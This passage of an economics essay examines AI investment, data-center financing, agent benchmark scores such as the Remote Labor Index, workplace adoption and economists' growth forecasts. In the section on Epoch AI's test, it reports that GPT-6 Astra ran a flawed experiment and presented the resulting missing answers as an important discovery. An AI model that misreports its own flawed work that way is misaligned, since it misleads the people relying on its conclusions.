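High stock prices can also be a sign of a bubble. Baker, in *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, argues that profits can justify these prices only if economy-wide productivity grows by 4 to 5 percent a year, or if profits take a much larger share of income. AI companies would also have to keep the gains despite competition, which he says did not happen with the internet. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that stock prices have run far ahead of prices in debt markets. This gap is weaker evidence of a bubble,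 since lenders don't share in the profits of a boom and so have less reason to pay for the chance of one.

The possibility of booms also makes stocks riskier, so investors should demand a higher return on them. The abstract gives an increase of about 3 percentage points, but that figure is for an economy that consists entirely of AI. If the AI sector is only as large as it becomes in the three scenarios, the increase is between 0.03 and 0.6 points.

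### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Wachter and Wachter also measure other people's predictions in booms. Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He now expects it around 2028. Wachter and Wachter treat it as 300 million additional workers, which could be 3 million copies working at 100 times human speed. If each worker produces $175,000 a year, the average for a cognitive worker, they add about $52 trillion a year, slightly more than employers now pay all the world's workers.

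By the paper's count, the AI sector produces $2.34 trillion a year after the first boom, so it would have to grow 22-fold. That would take about three more booms, one more than in the singularity scenario. Elon Musk's prediction that the economy will double within five or six years also goes beyond that scenario.

The $52 trillion figure is probably too high even if Amodei is right about the technology. It assumes that the last of the 300 million new workers adds as much as an average worker does today. With bottlenecks, each additional worker would add less.

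### Managers can be wrong together

If the companies invest rationally, their spending shows what they believe, but not that they are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and write that if the boom fails to come, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". Their formula would also have implied a large boom in the 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed.

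Those cables were still useful when demand caught up, but Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts only four years, so most of today's servers would no longer be useful if demand came five years late.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* describes how even excessive optimism could lead to a lasting increase in the stock of capital. High share prices encourage investment, which shifts income to the owners of capital. They save more as they get richer, and their savings can sustain the larger stock. The optimism has to last until the stock passes a certain size, which is harder to reach with equipment that wears out quickly.

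In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm expects the bubble to burst because the cost of running AI models is rising faster than revenue. The AI labs' accounts are inconclusive on this, since Anthropic is close to breaking even and OpenAI is far from it.

The five hyperscalers' beliefs are also less independent than their separate budgets suggest. The estimate of Amazon's spending in 2027 rests partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts of its chips, so it partly reflects those laboratories' own forecasts. It is also unclear whether every company has worked out what it expects to earn. When analysts asked in April about the return on Meta's spending, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a very technical question" (The Next Web, 2026).

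Companies can overbuild even if each judges AI correctly. Suppose one company will win a market worth $1 trillion and five companies have an equal chance. Each can reasonably spend up to $200 billion, so together they could spend the full $1 trillion, and four of them would get nothing. If each puts its own chance at 40 percent, they could spend $2 trillion. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that such races lead to too much investment.

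As a check, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor:

| | Spending in 2022 | Spending, 2024–2027 | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 |

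Wachter and Wachter conclude that the expected jump is large for each company too. But their check can't rule out a race in which all five companies expect to be the only survivor and at least four of them are wrong. The check applies the same formula to the same spending, so the five factors must average 2.7 when weighted by spending in 2022.

### The starting point and the coin flip

Much of the companies' spending in 2022, such as Amazon's on warehouses, had nothing to do with AI. If only half of the $155 billion went to AI, and the other spending has continued unchanged, the implied factor is 4.4 instead of 2.7. The companies would still have added the same $1,047 billion of AI equipment, so the moderate scenario hardly changes. The other two scenarios change more, because each further boom would multiply productivity by 4.4. Installed capital in the singularity scenario would double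 to about $26 trillion.

Slower depreciation lowers the factor. In an appendix, Wachter and Wachter try 15 percent a year instead of 25, because buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips. The companies then start with $1,033 billion of capital, and the implied factor is 2.2.

The 50 percent chance of further booms is an assumption, and no data went into it. Jessica Wachter defends it as the best way to model "nobody knows", since no event is more uncertain than a coin flip. But ignorance about AI doesn't explain why there should be one flip a year for two years, or why a win should be worth exactly another factor of 2.7. With a flip every six months, there could be four further booms. The average gain also depends strongly on the odds:

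| Chance of a boom each year | No further boom | One | Two | Average GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 9% |
| 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% | 16% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 26% |

Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* recommends using the moderate scenario and treating the other two as unlikely extremes. This is sensible because only the first boom comes from spending data.

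Even the estimate of the first boom assumes that companies ignored the possibility of later booms when they planned their spending through 2027. Data centers take years to build, so companies probably did consider it. Wachter and Wachter concede that this would make the factor somewhat smaller, but the effect could be large. If companies had assumed the same 50 percent odds all along, a factor of 1.9 would explain the same spending, and the GDP gains in the three scenarios would fall to about 3, 8 and 18 percent.

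### Why the factor could be too low

Other simplifications make the factor too small. The formula puts the whole expansion in 2024, so the new equipment needs three years of replacements before the end of 2027. But 44 percent of the money comes in 2027, and most of the equipment it buys will still be nearly new at the end of that year. In slides from May, Wachter and Wachter estimate that moving the expansion to the end of the period would raise the factor to between 3.4 and 5.0.

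Adding xAI and the smaller data center owners raises the factor to about 2.9. Forecasts have also risen since the paper came out. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Its 2027 forecast is about $150 billion above Wachter and Wachter's figure for the same six companies, which would add a little over 0.1 to the factor.

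Wachter and Wachter also assume that competition leaves companies with no more than the return investors require. If managers expect higher profits, hold back investment to keep prices up, or are cautious by temperament, they must believe in a larger boom than their spending suggests. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter therefore treat 2.7 as a minimum for the gain managers believe in, and as a maximum for the true gain if managers are too optimistic.

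### Who pays for the data centers

Spending reveals most about people's expectations when they risk their own money. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) describes how outsiders are financing more of the buildout. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that they will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed to meet the hyperscalers' additional demand for compute from 2025 to 2028, including about $800 billion from private credit funds. These funds lend investors' money without going through banks or the public bond market.

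His main example is Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt data center that Meta is building in Louisiana for about $30 billion. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the site under five successive four-year leases, starting in 2029. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

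Neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet for now, but the project pays at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds over $5 billion in total. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the arrangement is worthwhile for Meta because investors value the company like a software business that needs little capital, and a large debt could change that.

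Because of deals like this, reported capex leaves out some of what companies have committed to build. The rating agency Moody's counts $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, $660 billion of them off the balance sheet. Counting these commitments would raise Wachter and Wachter's factor. Meta still bears most of the risk of Hyperion, so its decision to build it is some evidence of what the company expects.

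The same isn't true of every developer. Loans typically cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost of data center buildings and their power equipment. A developer that puts $20 of its own money into a $100 building keeps whatever is left after repaying the lenders. If the lenders have no claim on its other assets, it can lose only the $20, so it may build even if it thinks the project will probably fail.

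The hyperscalers are running short of cash. S&P Global Ratings expects all six to spend more than their operations bring in in both 2026 and 2027, and ChannelWise reports that S&P projects no recovery until 2029. Amazon's cash flow after capital spending was minus $7.6 billion in the year to June, according to CFO Dive, and Meta's fell by 91 percent in the second quarter, to $784 million.

Oracle, whose spending implies the largest boom, is in the weakest position. Its capex reached 174 percent of operating cash flow in the last fiscal year. FactSet (2026) reports that S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating in July to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, partly because so much of Oracle's business depends on a few customers. According to PPC Land, S&P expects Oracle to fall nearly $42 billion short in the current fiscal year.

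S&P Global finds that investment relative to depreciation is already higher than at the peak of the dot-com boom, though the financing is not yet as fragile. Having to persuade lenders may restrain some managers' optimism. But debt also makes timing more important. Jessica Wachter thinks the productivity gain might arrive in 2034 instead of 2030, and by then many of the loans will have come due. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that if demand for compute fell, the hyperscalers could move their work into the data centers they own and leave the rented ones empty. The funds that lent the money would then take losses, even if AI later proved as productive as the builders expected.

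## How much paid work AI can do now: the Remote Labor Index and use at work

Investment data only measure what managers expect from AI, but researchers have also begun to test AI on work that clients once paid people to do. On the Remote Labor Index, one such test, the best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026. American workplaces have adopted AI much more gradually, and its effects on profits and productivity are still hard to find.

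### How the index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index by buying finished projects from freelancers and giving the same assignments to AI agents. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding a few dozen from other sources, they had 240 projects.

Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished work. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a recorded voice-over. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, but some projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The averages are 28.9 hours and $633, or about $22 an hour.

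Three evaluators each spend up to 20 minutes comparing the AI's work with the professional's. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other 94 percent of the time in 2025, but agreement was easy when nearly all the AI's work failed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

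The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio, game development and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking with the client, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. They also left out physical work, jobs whose results take months to appear and some programming that evaluators couldn't judge in a web browser.

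### From 6 projects to 99

The best published scores correspond to these numbers of projects:

| | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41 percent by about 6 points either way, so the increase is far too large to be luck.

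Better models probably explain most of the increase, but test conditions have also become more favorable. Each agent in the mid-2026 tests had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second AI criticized each draft, and the agent then revised it. A company that only subscribes to the same model, without this setup, would get worse results.

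The automation rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 building design. The first results were even lower when weighted by pay. The projects that Manus completed had cost clients $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the $143,991 total.

### What a 41 percent success rate is worth

An agent that succeeds 41 percent of the time is useful only if trying it is cheap. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer if the result is unusable. This saves money when

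cost of the AI attempt + cost of checking it < success rate × freelancer's price.

The table shows the most that an attempt and the check can cost together, assuming AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects:

| | Median project ($200) | Average project ($633) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (15.8%) | $32 | $100 |
| Fable 5.2 (41.3%) | $83 | $261 |

The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. Spending the full $150 would not have been worthwhile on either the median or the average project. At the same cost, Fable 5.2 would be worth trying on the average project but not on the median one. Cost should quickly become less of an obstacle if the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year.

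The cost of checking the work will not fall as fast, because a person still has to do it. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, but the judge accepted 17.9 percent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. A judge has to open the model in the right program to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at operating such programs. The evaluators in the original study could also compare the work with a professional's version, which ordinary clients don't have.

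### Work inside organizations

A freelance project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. To test models on an employee's kind of work, Epoch AI gave six of them 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to employees. But a manager would have rejected every result or sent it back.

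Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set a limit on their answers so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models, a claim that someone who read only the conclusion would have believed.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the standard. AI can still do some of Epoch AI's work. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. A test that drops tasks once AI has mastered them will keep showing failure until very few tasks are left.

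AI models score higher on tests with clearer instructions. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 75.5 percent, on multi-hour assignments in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare AI's work with a colleague's on tasks from dozens of occupations. Mazeika and colleagues described models as already near human level on that test in October 2025. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on a later version, which ranks models against each other. Yet Fable 5.2 completes nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, so being good at separate tasks is evidently different from finishing a whole job.

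The research group METR instead measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete half of the time, counted in the hours a person would need. On software tasks, this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. People often extend the trend to predict when AI will do a week's or a month's work in any office. But the Center for AI Safety found that this idea doesn't work for freelance projects, because AI succeeds about as often on long projects as on short ones. For example, current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a professional, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

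*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) applies a similar measure to OpenAI's own research. It estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to customers. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Few employers could justify spending that much per employee, though OpenAI doesn't pay list prices.

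### What this implies for the automatable share

Nobody has measured how much of the whole economy AI could automate, but the freelance results allow a rough guess. If AI could do 41 percent of the work that people can do remotely, and such work is a quarter of all work, as Benzell assumes, AI could automate about 10 percent of all work. If the same rate applied to all cognitive jobs, which make up 62 percent of US employment, the share would be 26 percent. The Anthropic Institute's figure for mid-2026, 14 percent, is between the two.

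The guess is too high if work inside organizations is harder for AI than freelance projects, as Epoch AI's test suggests. It could instead be too low, because AI may be able to do most of the tasks in projects that it fails as a whole. For example, a floor plan with one wrong wall counts as a failure, even though an architect could correct it in minutes.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this definition excludes most jobs, because they involve more than using a computer. An accountant also persuades clients, trains a junior colleague and answers for the result years later, and none of these tests measures that work.

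### How much companies use AI

Surveys of use give very different figures, mostly because they ask different questions:

| | Share |
|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | 25% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees who use it daily | 16% |
| US workers who give AI work they once gave to a coworker or contractor | 20% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

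The first figure comes from the Census Bureau, as reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). It counts every business equally, whatever its size, so it understates how many people work with AI. The next two come from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* and cover the third quarter of 2026. The fourth comes from a poll of 1,106 employed adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. It comes closest to measuring automation, but it counts a worker who has handed one small task to AI the same as one who has replaced an assistant with it.

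The last figure is from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of companies, and it has not risen since the previous survey. If AI were spreading through the economy as fast as its test scores are rising, more companies should have noticed it in their profits. The effects could still have grown at companies that already had them.

All of this is compatible with a very small automated share. If the 16 percent who use AI daily let it do a tenth of their work, and nobody else used it, AI would do 1.6 percent of the country's work. The tenth is illustrative, but the result is close to the 1.4 percent that the Anthropic Institute derived from records of what people use Claude for. A small share also fits with the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which equals about 0.2 percent of the world's wage bill.

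### Productivity and jobs

An effect this small would not show up in national productivity figures, and so far none has. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted measure of total factor productivity, which Frey cites, rose 0.2 percent over the year to late 2025. In January 2026, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that AI's effects on productivity and employment were still "too nascent to be reliably assessed."

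Epoch AI estimates that economic statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States but earns through chips made abroad. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Correcting it would make the economy look more productive, but the additional output would come from selling AI hardware and would not show whether the buyers of AI get more done.

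Studies of employment appear to disagree. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) is a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. AI is a plausible but unproven explanation, because technology companies also cut hiring after interest rates rose in 2022, which hurts beginners most. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole company, but a company short of money may cut its junior programmers before its junior salespeople.

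*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. AI saved its users about 3 percent of their working time, and any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 1 percent. This is compatible with companies hiring fewer beginners, because beginners are a small part of the workforce and hiring fewer of them can leave the averages unchanged. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could complete whole projects.

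### Why use lags behind ability

Companies first have to connect AI to their files, programs and rules. The Center for AI Safety did this in advance for every freelance project, but few offices have a similar setup. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all businesses. Work at computing and publishing firms already consists of code and text, which a language model can read and change directly, so the gap suggests that the difficulty of connecting AI strongly affects how many firms use it.

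Companies can also be held liable for their AI's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Employers therefore carry the full risk if they let an agent work alone, but they save much less if an employee checks everything it does.

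The largest savings require companies to reorganize. A lawyer who reviews contracts in half the time doesn't raise the firm's profit if the contracts then wait a week for a partner's signature. In McKinsey's survey from early 2025, redesigning work was more closely linked to an effect on profit than any of the other 24 practices. Only 21 percent of the companies using generative AI had fundamentally redesigned at least some of their work. The link may not be causal, since well-run companies may be better at both reorganizing and making money.

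Compute is scarce too, as Microsoft's and Anthropic's reports of unmet demand show, but it is unlikely to limit use for long. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with the best models, or billions with efficient open ones. An agent can work 168 hours a week. If an hour of its work replaced an hour of a person's, 33 million agents could do the work of about 140 million full-time employees, more than all the cognitive workers in the United States. The real number is lower because the chips also have to train models and serve consumers, and many agents' work will fail.

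Price also limits use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. They expect AI's effects to become even more uneven, with use of the best models concentrated in fields such as chip design, finance and drug research. If so, AI could bring in a lot of revenue while most occupations change little.

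### A delay or a lasting limit

People who expect rapid change think these obstacles will only delay it. Hong and colleagues offer a reason why use might then jump. Savings are small while a person has to stay involved to correct the AI's work. Once the work is reliably good enough, the employer can hand over the whole task, as Epoch AI did with its charts. On this view, scores can rise for years with little economic effect, until AI becomes reliable enough at many tasks within a short time. The rise from 6 freelance projects to 99 in about a year makes that easier to believe than it was in 2025.

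The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people, organizations and laws limit how fast a technology spreads, however fast it improves, and expect the process to take decades. Much of the evidence on use so far fits their view, but it would fit the early part of a fast expansion just as well, because growth from 1 to 2 percent of all work in a year attracts little notice.

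OpenAI's own research is a useful test because the company has the compute, the skills and strong reasons to use AI, so most of the usual obstacles are missing. Yet its agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received in October. This suggests that the agents' limited ability still prevents a good deal of use, even among the people who know the technology best, and that the lag between ability and use is shorter than the headline scores imply. It also means that use should grow as ability does, at least in companies like OpenAI, where the success rate doubled in seven months. For the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, the share of all tasks done with AI would have to grow almost that fast every year until 2030, in hospitals and insurance offices as well as AI laboratories.

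### Robots

AI is further behind on physical work. Jobs outside the cognitive group make up 38 percent of US employment, and a larger share in poorer countries, where many people farm. The software for robots improved noticeably in 2026. Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture, without specific training for some of the tasks. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. But a simulation and demonstrations chosen by the company are weak evidence that a robot could clean hotel rooms all day without breaking anything. Automating physical work also requires building enough robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, most of which repeat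 fixed movements in factories. Even if each did the work of five people, a year's production would replace fewer than 3 million of the world's more than 3 billion workers.

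## What forecasters and bond markets expect

Most economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 and the economy to grow at close to its usual rate. Bond investors seem to agree about growth, since they accept much lower interest rates than they would if they expected to be far richer soon. But forecasters have often underestimated AI, and interest rates could stay low even in a boom for several reasons.

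### A survey of economists and AI experts

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

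Respondents first gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists put the probability of slow progress at 39 percent, moderate progress at 47 percent and rapid progress at 14 percent. Superforecasters put rapid progress at 13 percent.

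Respondents then forecast the US economy four times, once taking everything into account and once for each of the three scenarios. These are the median answers overall and with rapid progress:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
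| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049, with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, start of 2030 | 61% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 59% | 60% | 59% | 61% |

The economists' combined forecasts give an 80 percent chance that growth averages between 0.7 and 4.6 percent a year up to 2030. If AI progresses rapidly, the 80 percent range is 1.2 to 6.4 percent. The median economist expects unemployment of 5 percent in 2030, or 6 percent with rapid progress.

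The final sample includes only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited, and its economists were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region, which changed the results little, but they couldn't adjust for interest in AI.

The economists also expect AI to assist with 10 percent of work hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. That much work costs employers about $2 trillion a year. If AI saves 26 to 36 percent of that, as the Anthropic Institute assumes, employers would pay at most $500–700 billion a year for AI. Steady hardware spending of $1 trillion a year requires $2 trillion in worldwide revenue, and the American share, in proportion to output, would be about $500 billion. The forecast is therefore just compatible with today's spending if AI companies collect nearly all the savings, but it is not compatible with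 spending several trillion dollars a year.

The economists seem to have underestimated the construction boom. They expected AI to use 4 percent of US electricity in 2030, or about 19 gigawatts on average. By Goldman Sachs' count, six American companies are buying about 41 gigawatts of data centers in 2026 and 2027. Some of these data centers will be abroad, and none will run at full power all the time, but 4 percent still looks low.

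The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of Karger's co-authors work, also surveys experts every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. Aigazine reports that LEAP's experts expected AI to assist with 18 percent of work hours by 2030, and private AI funding to double from its 2024 level to $260 billion. The funding figure appears to cover investment in private companies, so it can't be compared with data center spending.

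### Why better AI barely changes the growth forecasts

The economists' main growth forecast for 2025–2029 is close to their forecast with rapid progress, partly because the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030. The economy would have much weaker AI for most of the five years before that. If growth were 2.3 percent in each of the first three years, it would have to reach 4.8 percent in each of the last two to average 3.3 percent.

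But timing can't explain the forecast for 2045–2049. By then, AI would have surpassed people at most tasks for at least 15 years, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent. At that pace, output in 2050 would be 25 percent higher than in the economists' main forecast. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating all cognitive work adds 19 percent to output even if the people who used to do it produce nothing. Either the economists expect companies to leave most of AI's abilities unused for decades, or they didn't take the scenario literally.

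The reason they gave most often was slow adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Karger and colleagues find that economists disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about what rapid AI progress would do to it. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued instead that people disagree mainly about how good AI will get. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress adds about a percentage point to growth, moving from one end of that range to the other changes a growth forecast by only about 0.1 points. The economists' estimates of how much rapid progress would change growth vary much more. News of better models may therefore do little to bring their forecasts closer together.

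Experts were somewhat more optimistic in a later LEAP survey, from June and July 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects rapid progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5 percent in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance that growth is at least 10 percent.

GDP also leaves out much of what AI is worth to its users. The same experts estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect that figure to reach $1,500 by 2030. A subscription often costs about $20 a month, and only that payment counts toward GDP or helps pay for the hardware.

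Forecasts on the website Metaculus show a similar contrast between capability and growth. Since the fall of 2023, its users have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95 percent. Users also forecast the year in which explosive growth will first occur, but that forecast deserves less weight because only 144 people had contributed to it by June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for the site's main question on general AI.

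### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have tended to be too cautious about AI's abilities. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI reached that level in July 2025.

A single question is weak evidence, but forecasters have also had to keep raising their estimates of AI spending. When Karger's survey closed, the best AI agent could complete about 4 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the best now completes 41 percent. The respondents would probably consider slow progress less likely today.

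Economists' growth forecasts have held up better so far than their views on AI, since nothing like a boom has appeared in the statistics. Correcting those views might not change the growth forecasts much. Even if the median economist became certain of rapid AI progress, the growth forecast for 2025–2029 would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent.

### The interest-rate test

Bond investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore proposes using interest rates to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

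Suppose people expect to be 15 percent richer next year. An extra dollar will matter less to them then, so they want to spend more now, and they save less or borrow. Interest rates must rise until enough of them are willing to lend. In the simplest version, the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + g/σ,

where ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. If σ is 1, a dollar is worth 1/1.15, or 87 cents, to someone who has become 15 percent richer. With impatience of 1 percent, a lender then wants 1.15 × 1.01 = $1.16 back for each dollar, or 16 percent interest.

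Economists usually assume that σ is between 0.2 and 2. Inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.7 percent in May 2026, and the last column shows how much growth that implies:

| σ | Interest rate if growth is 2% | Interest rate if growth is 15% | Growth implied by a yield of 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 3% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

None of these values of σ makes the yield compatible with an expectation of 15 percent growth. Fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people who doubt they will be alive have less reason to save. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither such growth nor extinction soon. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online essay, they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

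Their data support the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high yields on inflation-protected bonds tended to precede high growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Forecasts from 89 countries show a similar pattern. But all this evidence comes from growth changing by a few percentage points, so applying it to 15 percent growth is an extrapolation.

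The test is also much better at ruling out certainty than at ruling out a small chance. Suppose growth per person will be 2 percent for the next four years and may then jump to 15 percent. With σ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent, a ten-year bond should yield:

| Chance that growth jumps | Yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 6.1% |
| 100% | 10.7% |

A 10 percent chance of the boom adds only 0.6 points to bond yields, less than the effect of a small change in σ. Yields therefore don't show whether investors dismiss the boom or consider it unlikely but possible.

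Bond yields don't rule out a smaller boom either. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), quoted by the economist Scott Sumner, Halperin calls a surge like that of the late 1990s "totally plausible." Such a surge could bring AI companies a lot of revenue without much effect on long-term interest rates.

### Bond yields and new models

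Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on some US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. Yields should rise if new models raise investors' expectations of growth. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. The yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline usually began before the release, perhaps because outsiders had already tested some of the models.

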